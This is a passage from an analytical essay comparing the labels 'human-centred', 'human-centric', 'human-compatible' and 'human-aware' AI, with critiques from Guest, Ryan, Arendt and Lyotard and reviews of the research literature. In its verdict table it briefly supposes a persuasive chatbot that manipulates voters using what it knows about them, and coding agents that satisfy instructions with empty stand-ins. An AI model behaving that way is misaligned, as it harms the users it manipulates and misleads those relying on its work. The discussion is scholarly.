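In a newer experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. These professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. Improving the software therefore helped, but adding a reviewer was not enough to prevent discrimination. Officials who handle benefits may have different training and more time, so the result might not apply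 fully to them.

*Better Together?* (2025) also gives evidence that people and algorithms can work well together in public services. It reports a field experiment with 4,681 child protection cases, in which teams decided which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later go into foster care. Giving teams the score improved children's wellbeing and halved disparities in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status.

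This is strong evidence against the view that algorithms always make such decisions worse. But the experiment compared teams that had the score with teams that did not, so it does not show how often people catch an algorithm's errors. The teams also used the score alongside other information to reach their own decision. An official asked to sign a finished decision has less reason to look at the rest of the file.

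Some government tools fall between these two arrangements. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a decision-support tool that a public register describes as leaving the final say to caseworkers. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers may trust Avola too much because it seems only to apply the law, and their managers may also see it that way.

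The signature protects people least when the same mistake affects everyone. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) includes Australia's Robodebt scheme among its cases on government benefits. The scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year to calculate whether they had been overpaid. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and claimed benefits for the other six would seem to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including while unemployed. An official reviewing her file would find the error only by questioning the method, because the arithmetic would be correct.

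The case passes the human-in-the-loop test if the label requires only human approval. "Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI" sets a stricter condition, that the result should be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. An official who signs hundreds of decisions a day without time to read them would not meet that condition.

For similar reasons, the signature does not make the decision human-centric. After the SCHUFA ruling, a lawyer would examine how much the software actually influenced the decision, whether the claimant could challenge the result and whether the system discriminated. The decision could be human-centric in an office with time, training and a working appeals process, so the judgment depends on whether the label refers to legal procedures or to their effect.

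The system isn't human-centred if nobody designed the work around the claimant or around what officials need to notice errors. The Dignums would judge a well-run office with the same software differently, whereas under a definition limited to the software, the answer would be the same for both offices. The software models neither the official nor the claimant, so it is not human-aware. It applies fixed rules, so it is not human-compatible either. That may be right for a benefits system, since entitlement to support should depend on the law rather than on a machine's estimate of what people want.

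### The verdicts together

An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on a disputed definition. The chatbot is the version that models its users well.

| System | Human-centred | Human-centric | Human-compatible | Human-aware | Human in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary rover | Yes* | Yes, trivially | No | No | For the plan, not the steering |
| Persuasive chatbot | No* | No* | No | Yes* | No |
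| Coding agents | Yes* | Yes, trivially | No | Partly | Only for the final result |
| Benefits decision | No* | No* | No | No | Yes* |

None of the four systems is human-compatible, because none has the kind of objective Russell proposes. The label therefore does not distinguish the harmless rover from the manipulative chatbot.

The chatbot is the clearest example of a system that is human-aware but not human-centred, because it uses information about a voter against her. The rover is human-centred without being human-aware, since its operators can direct it well even though it has no information about them.

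The benefits decision shows that a system can have a human in the loop without being human-centric. An official approves every result, but a claimant may still lose money because of an error that no official was in a position to see. The coding agents show how human-centred differs from human-compatible. Sumner kept control by watching for literal readings of his instructions and correcting them, so his control depended on noticing the empty stand-ins.

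## Objections to the word "human"

Several of the verdicts on the four systems depended on which people a label covers. Some critics object to the word "human" itself, either because they think it fits every AI system ever made or because they think it leaves out most of what matters, including much of human life.

### Does all AI depend on people?

The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest of Radboud University takes the first view. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to take over some human cognitive labour, however little. An abacus qualifies, and so does an alarm clock. Reduced to its steps, her argument is:

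1. AI is any relationship in which an artefact appears to do part of people's cognitive work.
2. Every such relationship depends on human cognition, whether it comes from the user, from programmers and data workers out of sight, or from the ability that the artefact copies.
3. A label that fits every case cannot mark off one kind.
4. "Human-centred" therefore does not mark off a kind of AI.

The best reply is that "centred" has two meanings. Guest's second premise is about what AI depends on, while most proponents of human-centred AI are talking about whom designers should plan for. Every hospital depends on patients, but some schedule appointments to suit the consultants, so "patient-centred" can still distinguish one hospital from another. Guest seems to need a similar distinction, because she asks the field to recognise when AI takes skills away from people and to act on it.

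This reply does not answer her point about hidden workers. To make its chatbot safer, OpenAI built a filter for toxic text, partly from examples labelled by outsourced workers in Kenya. The workers read descriptions of abuse, and Time magazine reported in 2023 that they earned less than $2 an hour. They are not users, operators or people affected by the chatbot's answers, and Shneiderman's chart does not account for them. A chatbot could therefore score well on both axes regardless of what its developer paid such workers.

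Guest also wants the field to stop using human performance as a benchmark, because a program can match people's answers without working the way people do. This is a fair objection to inferring a mind from a test score. But a bank needs only the score to find out whether a program spots forged signatures better than its clerks do.

### The abacus, the calculator and the chatbot

To tell good relationships from bad ones, Guest divides them into three types, which can overlap.

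| Type | Usual value | Effect on people's skills | Hidden labour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Beneficial | They gain skills | Possible | An abacus |
| Replacement | Neutral | No change | Minimal | A calculator, for an adult who can add |
| Displacement | Harmful | They lose skills | Maximal | A chatbot in place of human company |

An abacus does nothing without a trained user, and learning to use one improves mental arithmetic. A calculator does the arithmetic itself, so the user needs to know only the numbers and the operation. Adults keep the skills they had, though Guest grants that long division may fade. But she classifies the calculator as displacement for a child who has not learned to add. The child gets answers without learning how to find them, and is stuck when a sum is too large for the display.

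The type therefore depends on the user as well as the device. Yet in discussing current AI, Guest compares a language model with essay writing, an image generator with an artist and a chatbot with companionship, and classes all three as harmful, deskilling displacement without distinguishing between kinds of user. By her reasoning about the calculator, a pupil who hands in a generated essay should be classed differently from a journalist who asks a language model for objections to a finished draft, because the journalist still wrote the draft.

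In one study she cites, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey mathematics exercises, some with help from GPT-4. Pupils with an ordinary chat version did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. Pupils with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers did 127 per cent better in practice than those without AI, and about the same in the exam. The ordinary version fits Guest's description of displacement. The version with hints looks more like replacement, since it neither harmed nor improved what pupils could do alone.

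Guest argues that a chatbot should do little for users' loneliness if they know it is not a person, and that the harm may be worse if they start to believe it is one. The first claim is doubtful. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least for a short time. But when OpenAI and MIT followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks, those who chose to use a chatbot more were lonelier at the end, although loneliness may also have led them to use it more.

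The image generator shows that "displacement" covers two kinds of harm, loss of skill and loss of work. Someone who never learned to draw has no drawing skill to lose, while an illustrator who loses commissions may lose both practice and income. Guest treats lost work inconsistently. She calls the alarm clock a neutral replacement for Mary Smith, whose trade was waking dockers in London in 1931, but says digital computers harmfully displaced the women who did NASA's calculations by hand.

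Her verdict on chatbots is convincing when the program does the whole task for someone who needed to practise it, but it does not hold for every use. Her three types therefore work better for judging how a particular person uses a product than for judging the product itself.

### Which assumptions do Ryan's targets hold?

Ryan objects to how the literature on human-centred AI portrays people. His search in February 2023 returned 334 results. He discarded 314, most because they were not explicitly about human-centred AI or contained little about its values, and examined the other 20 using the ideas of the French philosopher Michel Foucault.

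In *The Order of Things* (1966), Foucault argued that "man" is a recent invention. He did not mean the species. Before about 1800, on his account, people might think of themselves as mortals, subjects of a king or souls awaiting judgement, but not as beings who are both the investigator and the thing under investigation. That idea came with the human sciences, and it could disappear again. Ryan's use of this comes to roughly the following:

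1. What counts as human changes over time, and people have used definitions of it to exclude and harm others.
2. A goal for designers needs a reasonably settled meaning.
3. Human-centred AI aims to combine people with machines, which will unsettle the meaning further.
4. "Human" is therefore an unreliable guide for designers, and possibly a dangerous one.

Defenders of the word can answer that designers seldom need a definition of "human". The designer of a pain pump has to know whether the patient is in pain, but doesn't have to decide what makes the patient human. Ryan's examples of exclusion include the propaganda that called Jews rats and Tutsis cockroaches. Such examples are a reason to apply the word to everyone, as human rights law does, but not obviously a reason to give it up.

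The third premise depends on Ryan's claim that these authors consider merging people with AI desirable and harmless. Shneiderman, whom he cites, is a poor example, because he rejects even comparing AI to a teammate. *New research paradigms and agenda of human factors science* (2022), a Chinese paper that also supports human-centred AI, is closer to the view Ryan attacks, because it describes intelligent systems as both tools and teammates.

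But even teammates remain separate. Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, and his example was a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other without becoming one organism. Ryan does quote Albrecht Schmidt's warning that people who do not use AI will be at a major disadvantage. The warning supports Ryan's more practical worry that others will value non-users less, which could happen in any office without anyone becoming a hybrid. None of the passages he quotes contains a claim that combining people and AI is free of problems.

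In 2020 Shneiderman called for a "second Copernican Revolution" that would put people at the centre of AI, where he thinks algorithms are now. Ryan finds the metaphor odd, since Copernicus is famous for moving humanity away from the centre. He also searched the web for "machine-centred AI" and found only articles about human-centred AI. He takes this as a sign that supporters of human-centred AI are attacking a position nobody holds. But developers can neglect users without having a name for it, for example by asking nurses about a program only after building it.

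Foucault's history does not support Ryan's argument much here. It shows that people are at the centre of modern knowledge as things to study. An advertising company may know its users in great detail and use that knowledge against them. This is part of Shneiderman's complaint about "surveillance capitalism" in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology.

Ryan also attributes to the literature a belief that AI is the next step in continuous human progress and that nobody can opt out. Schmidt comes close to this view, comparing opting out to putting one's head in the sand, but Shneiderman does not. He argues against home robots that clear the table for older people. He would rather put a small dishwasher beside the table, or use software to match volunteers who deliver meals with people who would enjoy their company.

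Ryan also charges that human-centred AI is at heart a Western, rationalist ideology. Shneiderman blames rationalism for machine-centred AI and presents his own approach as an empiricist alternative, based on watching people use things. That answers the charge of rationalism, but his heroes, who include Leonardo da Vinci and David Hume, are all Western.

Several of the 20 texts do claim that more human control will reduce bias. Ryan sees a contradiction, because the same texts attribute the bias to people. But a second person may notice a prejudice that the first one missed, just as a proofreader can correct a writer's mistakes. Besides human control, Shneiderman recommends testing the training data for fairness, recording what a system did, and giving people explanations that let them challenge a decision. Still, the recruiters and bankers in the experiment by Gaudeul's team followed a discriminatory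 system as readily as a fair one. This result supports Ryan's conclusion better than his own argument does.

Ryan suspects that sorting people into categories is the deeper cause of bias. That may often be true, but detecting bias also requires categories. A regulator cannot tell whether a lending program refuses women more often than equally qualified men without knowing which applicants are women.

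### Political life and the "inhuman"

*Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (AI & Society, 2025) identifies five traits in the literature's picture of people: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. Roughly, people in this picture are much alike, each is considered alone, they use things to reach goals, their inner states are what matters, and they stand apart from the rest of nature. The paper contrasts this picture with the work of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt.

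In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt distinguished labour, which produces things to consume, from work, which makes lasting objects, and from action, in which people start something new together. FreedomLab's *ChatGPT and the place of the human being in an automated society* describes action as the condition of politics. Arendt thought that it needs people in the plural. They find life meaningful, in a passage quoted by Levine, in *the worlds we can lose when intelligence becomes artificial*, "only because they can talk with and make sense to each other". The objection can be put this way:

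1. The literature on human-centred AI pictures people as separate individuals with needs and goals.
2. Human life is essentially political, because different people have to settle common matters by speaking and acting together.
3. A system can serve every individual well and still damage their ability to do this.
4. Human-centred AI therefore has to consider political life as well as individual needs.

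Suppose a town's chatbot answers each complaint about a new road so helpfully that nobody comes to the public meeting. Every resident is satisfied, but none of them learns that the neighbours object to the same junction. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, each claimant also dealt with the problem separately, through a letter about their own debt, but volunteers collected their stories on a website called Not My Debt. This made it easier to see that the fault lay in the method used to calculate the debts.

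Defenders can point to exceptions. Cooley wanted workers to have power over technology, and Shneiderman's 2020 paper names social participation and social justice among its aims. His slogan is "Humans in the group; computers in the loop". However, social life is only part of what Arendt meant. A volunteer who delivers meals, for example, gives an older person company but no vote on the social care budget.

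*Human-centricity in AI governance* argues that policymakers borrowed the idea of human-centricity from human-centred design without working out how to adapt it to public government. A designer can ask users which of two screens they prefer, but a government also has to decide who may take part in the decision and what happens to those who lose.

Correcting all five traits at once could do harm. If software wrongly accuses an immigrant of fraud, universalism lets her appeal to a right that her neighbours cannot vote away. Arendt, who was stateless for years, would have added that such rights mean little without a political community that enforces them. The two ideas support each other, so the Arendtian critique works better as an addition to human-centric law than as a replacement.

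In *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI*, Braun and Meacham (2024) use the work of another French philosopher, Jean-François Lyotard, to make a related case. Lyotard used "inhuman" both for a system of development that values only efficiency and for something in people that no education or system fully shapes, such as the openness of a child. He also told a fable about what might leave the Earth before the sun dies: a human with a brain or a brain with its human. *Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe* reads the fable as a plea to watch for the erosion of humanity now.

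Braun and Meacham want the human in human-centred AI to include performativity, vulnerability and novelty. Lyotard often used "performativity" for a system's efficiency, but as a side of being human it more naturally means that people partly become who they are through what they say and do. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Designers tend to plan for a capable person whose abilities and wishes are already settled.
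2. People are also vulnerable, still changing and able to do something unexpected.
3. A system built for the settled person will misjudge the others or fail to recognise them.
4. Human-centred AI therefore needs a broader idea of the human.

They connect this with epistemic injustice, which is wronging people as sources of knowledge, for instance by not believing them because of who they are. A program that scores job interviews might mark down a candidate who stammers because it treats fluent speech as a sign of competence.

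Designers can fairly say they already have methods for some of this. Accessible design starts from the needs of people with disabilities, and under ISO 9241-210 the team would test the interview program with a range of candidates. Novelty is harder to plan for, because nobody can test a system with ideas people haven't had yet. Braun and Meacham hope to enrich human-centred AI rather than abolish it, so the disagreement is mostly about whether current methods go far enough. Designers can't determine that from Braun and Meacham's three dimensions alone.

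### Animals, ecosystems and AI systems

All these critics are concerned with people. ArtsJournal's *Maybe Human-Centric Design Isn’t The Best Way To Design?* quotes an essay from the magazine Psyche that objects to giving people the central place at all. The essay blames an exclusive focus on humans for the ecological crisis and hopes that AI will lead to "less extractive" relationships with other organisms. For animals, the argument is:

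1. Animals that can suffer matter for their own sake.
2. AI systems affect them, for example by controlling food, light and ventilation on farms.
3. A label that names only people encourages designers to ignore animals, or to count them only as useful to people.
4. The label therefore encourages designers to neglect beings that matter.

Some evidence supports the third premise. Ryan notes that only five of the 84 sets of AI guidelines in a 2019 analysis mentioned sentient creatures, the planet or the environment, usually because of their value to people. He finds the same attitude in the paper by Ozmen Garibay's group. Russell's first principle has a similar effect, since a machine that pursues only human preferences will protect a hen only as far as people care about hens.

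The usual reply is that putting people first need not mean caring only about them. A children's hospital puts children first without treating their parents as worthless. The EU's expert group gave humans a unique moral status but still called for considering other living beings, and Shneiderman's 2020 paper includes environmental protection.

How good this reply is depends on how strong the priority for people is. If any benefit to people, however small, outweighs any harm to animals, a farm's software may crowd the birds further to save a penny per chicken, and the promised consideration never changes a decision. Under a weaker priority, a designer might count one bird's suffering as a hundredth of a person's. A shed of 30,000 birds would then count as much as 300 people, which is enough to outweigh many small savings and so change decisions. Few texts on human-centred AI specify which kind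 of priority people should have.

An objection on behalf of ecosystems needs a premise other than suffering, because a river cannot suffer. Some philosophers think that rivers and species matter for their own sake, while others think they matter only because people and animals depend on them. A human-centred designer can accept the second view without changing the label, as long as "people" includes those who will need the river in a century.

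The case for including AI systems is the least certain. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have morally important interests, and that companies should start assessing this. Suleyman argued in 2025 that companies should build AI for people and avoid making it seem like a person. Guest would reject the premise, since she thinks studying such systems with psychological methods assumes they are comparable to living minds.

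Whether an AI system has experiences matters for the labels because most of them recommend human control. Switching off a system that has no experiences wrongs nobody. If a system might have experiences, people could still put their own safety first, but they would have to justify treating it badly when nothing important was at stake.

### Other words for the centre

Critics and designers have proposed several replacements for "human-centred". In *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024) argue for a "social-centered" approach. They observe that OpenAI relied mainly on individuals to test early versions of ChatGPT. Raters compared answers, more than 50 outside experts probed GPT-4 for faults, and users clicked thumbs up or down. These methods can show whether an answer is false or offensive, but not what happens to a school or a court when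 millions of people use the program.

One of their cases is Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed the scandal. Other people's conversations with ChatGPT harmed him, so a survey of satisfied users would have missed him. Wang and colleagues add that a prominent person can afford lawyers, while a job applicant might never learn why an employer lost interest.

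Their university example shows how a fix can harm some people more than others. In 2023 OpenAI released a detector for AI-written text, then withdrew it within months. It caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. In a class of 100 where 20 students had used AI, it would on average have caught about five of them and wrongly accused about seven of the other 80. Early research also found that such detectors often misjudged the work of non-native English speakers.

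Wang and colleagues recommend involving social scientists and affected groups early, and releasing a system first to populations that it is likely to affect heavily, much as drug companies run trials. This addresses the complaint about individualism well, but they admit that researchers would still choose which communities to consult and on what terms. The approach also differs less from human-centred AI than its name suggests, because James Landay of Stanford already says that human-centred AI must consider users, communities and society.

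Community-centred AI gives a particular group a say in what developers build. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech from volunteers in ten days to build speech recognition for the Māori language, and has kept control of the data. This approach is a good answer to the charge of universalism, and to the Arendtian one if members can refuse a project as well as contribute to it. But communities disagree internally, and somebody has to speak for them. In 1964 the United States required "maximum feasible participation" by residents in its local anti-poverty programmes, and residents and city governments soon fought over what that meant. Representation is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because its users belong to thousands of communities that want different things from it.

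Donald Norman, who helped make "user-centred" a common term, now prefers "humanity-centred". In *Design for a Better World* (2023), he asks designers to address root causes, think about long-term effects, work with communities and consider all living things and the physical environment. This approach would take into account the Kenyan data workers, future generations and the river. It does little to answer critics of universalism, because "humanity" is even more general than "human". It also gives no rule for cases where cheaper electricity for a data centre helps people in one country and pollutes the air in another.

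More-than-human design goes furthest in answering the objection about animals and ecosystems, because it treats other species as participants whose interests count directly, though people still have to speak for them. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and appointed two human guardians for it, and an AI project could appoint similar representatives. They would face conflicts among the beings they represent. Suppose a trap uses a camera to recognise stoats and kills them before they eat kiwi chicks. Someone concerned for the ecosystem may welcome the trap, but someone concerned for each animal has to weigh the stoat against the chick. The term "more-than-human" covers both views, and it does not specify whether the program in the trap could ever be one of the beings that count.

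## Whether research goals changed with the vocabulary

Even if "human" is as vague as its critics think, the labels may have led researchers who adopted them after 2016 to work on problems that AI research had neglected. Or those researchers may have continued the same work under a new name.

### What each claim predicts

More papers will use the labels if either claim is true, so a rising number of papers can't show which one is right. The table shows where the claims differ.

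| Evidence | If researchers renamed existing work | If the labels redirected research |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of labelled papers | Older fields already covered them | Some are new |
| Measures of success | The same as before | Some are new, and older systems may do badly on them |
| Researchers | The same groups under a new name | Some move to a different subject |
| Papers without the label | No change | Some change, as the ideas spread |
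| Costs | Nobody gives anything up | Some people accept a cost, such as lower accuracy or a later release |

Human-centred AI may be a new name for older goals, because designers had used the adjective for decades. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) looks at one older tradition, socio-technical design, which goes back to studies of British coal mines around 1950. Designers in this tradition plan a technology together with the organisation of work around it. One of the principles that Albert Cherns published in 1976 was that a design is never complete, because people have to keep revising a system while they use it. Similarly, Ozmen Garibay's group advises that oversight should continue for as long as an AI system is in use.

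Even if research goals did change, something other than the new vocabulary might have caused it. For example, if researchers began to study explanations because a defence agency was funding that work, the label contributed little to the change.

### Counting papers

On 7 July 2022, Schmager and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 215 records. Ryan searched the same database on 1 February 2023 and found 1,657, all but 18 of them published since 2019. The almost eightfold difference does not necessarily mean that the literature grew that much in the seven months between the searches.

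The two totals probably differ mostly because the searches covered different parts of each record. Schmager and colleagues searched titles, abstracts and keywords, while Ryan searched every field, which in Scopus includes the list of references. A paper about crop disease that cites one article called "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence" would count towards Ryan's total even if the phrase appeared nowhere else in the paper.

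The choice of search terms also affects what a review finds. *Building Symbiotic AI*, a 2025 review of work on the EU's AI Act, used "human-centric" as a keyword and left out "human-centred", on the ground that the Act treats the two as different approaches, but one of its five search strings includes "human-centered". *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) searched four conferences for any of the three labels in its title. The same search of American patents returned 67 results, but 39 were irrelevant, including some that matched only because they contained the words "responsible for AI".

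In *Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods*, Bevilacqua, Bailoni and colleagues (2025) searched three databases for studies that applied human-centred AI to design. The table compares their search with the others.

| Review | Where it looked | Records found | Papers kept after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmager and colleagues | Scopus: titles, abstracts and keywords | 215 | 109 |
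| Ryan | Scopus: all fields | 1,657 | Total not screened |
| Tahaei and colleagues | Four conferences: anywhere in the text | 228 | 164 |
| Bevilacqua and colleagues | PubMed, ScienceDirect and IEEE Xplore | 1,035 | 14 |
| *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles* | Google Scholar, with a second phrase such as "design principles" | 163 to 351 per search | 13 |

The share of papers each review kept depends on its purpose, so a low share doesn't mean the excluded papers were worthless. The totals range from 13 papers to 1,657, so it is unwise to quote any of them as the size of the field.

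The number of AI papers was rising anyway. Stanford's AI Index counted about 88,000 in 2010 and more than 240,000 in 2022. All the labelled papers Ryan found from 2019 onwards amount to less than 1 per cent of the 2022 total. The comparison is rough because the databases differ, but it suggests that even if every labelled paper had a new goal, AI research as a whole would have changed little.

Neither Scopus total measures a change of goals, because neither includes information about what researchers were trying to do before. A study could measure this by following the same research groups from before they adopted a label until some years afterwards, and comparing the problems they chose and the results they counted as success. None of these reviews did that. Schmager and colleagues also excluded papers that discussed purely technical improvements, so their review may have missed some ordinary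 engineering work with "human-centred" added to the abstract.

### What the labelled papers are about

About two thirds of the 109 papers in Schmager and colleagues' review did not define human-centred AI, and the rest defined it in different ways. Without an agreed definition, researchers could apply the term to almost any project. Renaming existing work would therefore have been easy, but the review does not show how often this happened.

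Capel and Brereton (2023), in *What is Human-Centered about Human-Centered AI?*, mapped research that explicitly used the label or a close variant, such as "human-centered machine learning". They found four clusters:

- explaining AI systems and making them interpretable;
- human-centred ways to design and evaluate AI;
- people teaming with AI;
- ethical AI.

At least three of these areas already had a literature when Shneiderman published his framework in 2020. DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced a large programme on explainable AI in 2016. Klein and colleagues set out the problems of teaming in 2004, and the ISO standard for human-centred design dates from 2010. This supports the claim that existing research was renamed, or at least regrouped. Capel and Brereton described ethical AI and interaction with AI as emerging areas, so more of the work there may be new.

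Xu sees the same history more favourably, as a single approach that researchers have developed in several areas. One of his examples, human-centred explainable AI, gives this view some support. Much of the early technical work on explanation tried to identify which parts of the input most influenced a model's output. Human-centred work also considers who wants the explanation and why, which changes what counts as a good one. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, while a regulator may want to know whether the model treats women differently. A list of influential inputs might not answer either question.

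The conferences that publish this work give mixed evidence. Of the 164 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, 102 came from two human-computer interaction conferences that date from the 1980s, where research on users was already normal. The other 62 came from two conferences on the ethics and fairness of AI, which began in 2018 and 2019. A new conference is better evidence of change than a new phrase, because researchers can publish work there that older conferences might have rejected. However, neither of the new conferences has "human-centred" in its name.

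Most of the 164 papers were about governance, fairness or explanation, and fewer were about privacy, security or human flourishing. Tahaei and colleagues worry that this emphasis leaves researchers unprepared for other harms. The emphasis is also some evidence against a strong version of the redirection claim, since human flourishing would presumably be one of the larger themes if the label had led researchers to begin with what people need.

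Bevilacqua and colleagues found even less sign of a distinctive method. Only three of the 14 studies they reviewed used human-centred design methods as such, and two used personas, invented but realistic users that help designers imagine whom they are designing for. Six studies named trustworthiness as a design principle, while only three named users' needs. None compared one design technique with another, so they don't show whether human-centred methods produce better systems. The sample is small, and nearly half of it is conference abstracts, which leave little room to describe a method. Still, all 14 studies had passed a screening for applications to design.

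The label also seems to cover some of AI's oldest aims. *Understanding Human-Centred AI*, a later review by Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2025), sorts the purposes in the literature into augmentation, automation and AI autonomy. Shneiderman's framework includes both augmentation and automation. But a researcher in 1990 could have described the goal of making a system more autonomous in the same way, and would have had no reason to call it human-centred.

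### What developers say they do

Interviews and surveys can provide evidence beyond the wording of papers. Aung Pyae (2025) drew up a framework of 26 attributes of human-centredness with the help of AI practitioners. Its four tiers are ethical foundations (such as fairness and transparency), usability, emotional and cognitive qualities, and personalisation. The framework helps show what practitioners think the label should mean, but not what they work on, since practitioners who agree that fairness matters may still spend all their time on accuracy.

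Bingley, Curtis and colleagues (2023), in *Where is the human in human-centered AI?*, asked 75 developers and 130 users open questions and sorted the answers into themes. Both groups agreed that a system has to work well. Developers were also concerned with ethics, privacy and security, as guidelines for human-centred AI recommend, but these were not important themes in users' answers. When users described good experiences, they emphasised the social impact of AI, which was less of a priority for developers. Users also cared more about whether AI understood them than whether they understood it.

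Developers' concerns may have matched the guidelines because the guidelines had worked, or because laws on privacy and discrimination require attention to the same things. A single survey can't show what developers cared about ten years earlier. Another possible reason users rarely mention privacy is that they don't notice when a company protects it. Tahaei and colleagues, citing other research, suggest that average users may care more about privacy and safety than about fairness. The disagreement may come from the questions, since someone describing a good experience with a chatbot has little reason to mention data protection.

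Bingley and colleagues conclude that developers concentrate on avoiding harm and should pay more attention to what people need in their lives. Their finding about being understood fits poorly with the largest cluster of research on explanation, which tries to help people understand the machine. It fits better with human-aware AI, since Kambhampati wanted the machine to do more of the understanding.

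*Human Centered AI Design in Reality* (2023) reports interviews with practitioners from 12 companies in Finland that develop AI, and concentrates on the early stages of their projects. It identifies four problems:

- human-centred work takes place apart from technical development;
- clients are the main source of information about what users need;
- it is hard to know in advance what an AI system will be able to do;
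- practitioners lack an understanding of AI in terms of values.

Because of the first two problems, a company could use human-centred methods sincerely and still build what it would have built anyway. Suppose a hospital orders software to decide which patients a nurse should see first. Its managers tell the developer what nurses need, a designer makes the screens clear, and a separate team trains the model to predict which patients are most ill. If the nurses mainly need to know which patients have got worse since the last round, nobody on the project is likely to find out in time. The third problem makes this worse, because a designer cannot easily show nurses a prototype when the engineers don't yet know what the model can do.

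The findings mostly support the sceptics, and they are better evidence about practice than the wording of abstracts. But the interviews covered only twelve companies in one country and took place before most businesses had begun to use generative AI.

### Machine-learning papers in general

If the labels redirected AI research as a whole, papers that never mention them should have changed too. The best-known study of what such papers value is *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues. It is now mainly useful as a record of what the field valued before the labels had spread widely.

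*Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's doctoral thesis, describes the method. The team took the most highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008–09 and 2018–19. They read the sections that justified the work and marked each sentence that presented some quality as desirable. They also rated how far each paper used technical or social problems to justify its contribution. Agreement between annotators was reasonable for judgements of this kind, at 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

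Birhane and colleagues found that only 15 of 100 highly cited papers connected their project to a need in society, and only one discussed possible negative effects. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value, appearing in 87 per cent of the papers in an earlier version of the study. Ties between highly cited papers and large technology companies had also grown closer over the decade, Birhane and colleagues found.

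These results support Shneiderman's complaint that AI researchers put algorithms first and weaken Ryan's objection that nobody holds a machine-centred view. Researchers left people out of 85% of their justifications without needing to call themselves machine-centred. However, highly cited papers may not be typical, and a paper on a faster training method can help people without explaining how.

The study can't show whether the labels changed anything, because its most recent papers date from 2019, the year Stanford launched its institute. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a later repeat of it, but uses a different method. It analysed 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022 in 86 conferences and journals for ten values, including performance, novelty, usability,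 social implications, and a combined category of fairness, bias, privacy and ethics.

Two of the researchers first labelled 1,032 sentences by hand. The team then built lists of words and phrases to detect each value automatically. On sentences set aside for testing, these lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where the maximum is 1. Simple word lists did better than language models on at least five of the ten values.

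Seven of the ten values became more common in abstracts from AI fields such as machine learning, computer vision and robotics. This suggests that authors had become more explicit about values in general, not that they had changed their goals, because a field that changes its priorities would usually emphasise some things at the expense of others. Jiang and colleagues interpret the rise in much the same way. They also found that computer vision, for example, still emphasised performance, generalisation and novelty.

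A word list is a poor way to tell whether research goals changed. If researchers had started to write "fair" and "usable" in their abstracts while doing the same work, the lists would have shown a change in values. The reading by Birhane's team is slower but better suited, because a reader can tell whether a social need motivates a paper or is only mentioned in its first sentence. Someone would have to repeat that reading on papers from after 2022 to show whether the 15 per cent has risen.

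Even then, the labels might not have caused the change. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to discuss the wider impact of their work, including possible harms, and from 2021 it included questions about negative effects in a checklist. A repeat of the study would probably find more than one paper in 100 that mentioned harm, partly because the organisers had made authors think about it.

### Where the work did change

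The clearest new problems came from human-compatible and human-aware AI. In assistance games, a machine has to learn its objective from a person, and in model reconciliation, an explanation depends on what the listener already believes. Both led to theorems, algorithms and experiments that would make no sense if they were simply relabelled "optimisation" or "planning".

The labels did not cause the first of these results, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues released their paper on assistance games in June 2016, about two months before the Berkeley centre opened. Russell and his students already had the idea, and the name and the grant helped them and others continue with it. Some of the centre's research probably depended on Open Philanthropy's money, but a grant labelled "value alignment" might have paid for the same work.

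Researchers connected with the Berkeley centre also changed what counts as success in one kind of experiment. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and deliver soup. AI players trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies but much worse with people, who moved differently from the copies. Players trained with a model of human behaviour worked better with people. A researcher who measured only how well two copies of a program played together would have chosen the system that worked worse with people.

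A system that looked excellent on the old measure looked mediocre on the new one, which is the kind of evidence to expect if the redirection claim is true. Other researchers, including many who do not call their work human-compatible, have since used the game widely to study cooperation with people. It still has much less influence than the mathematics and programming benchmarks that companies use to compare their latest models.

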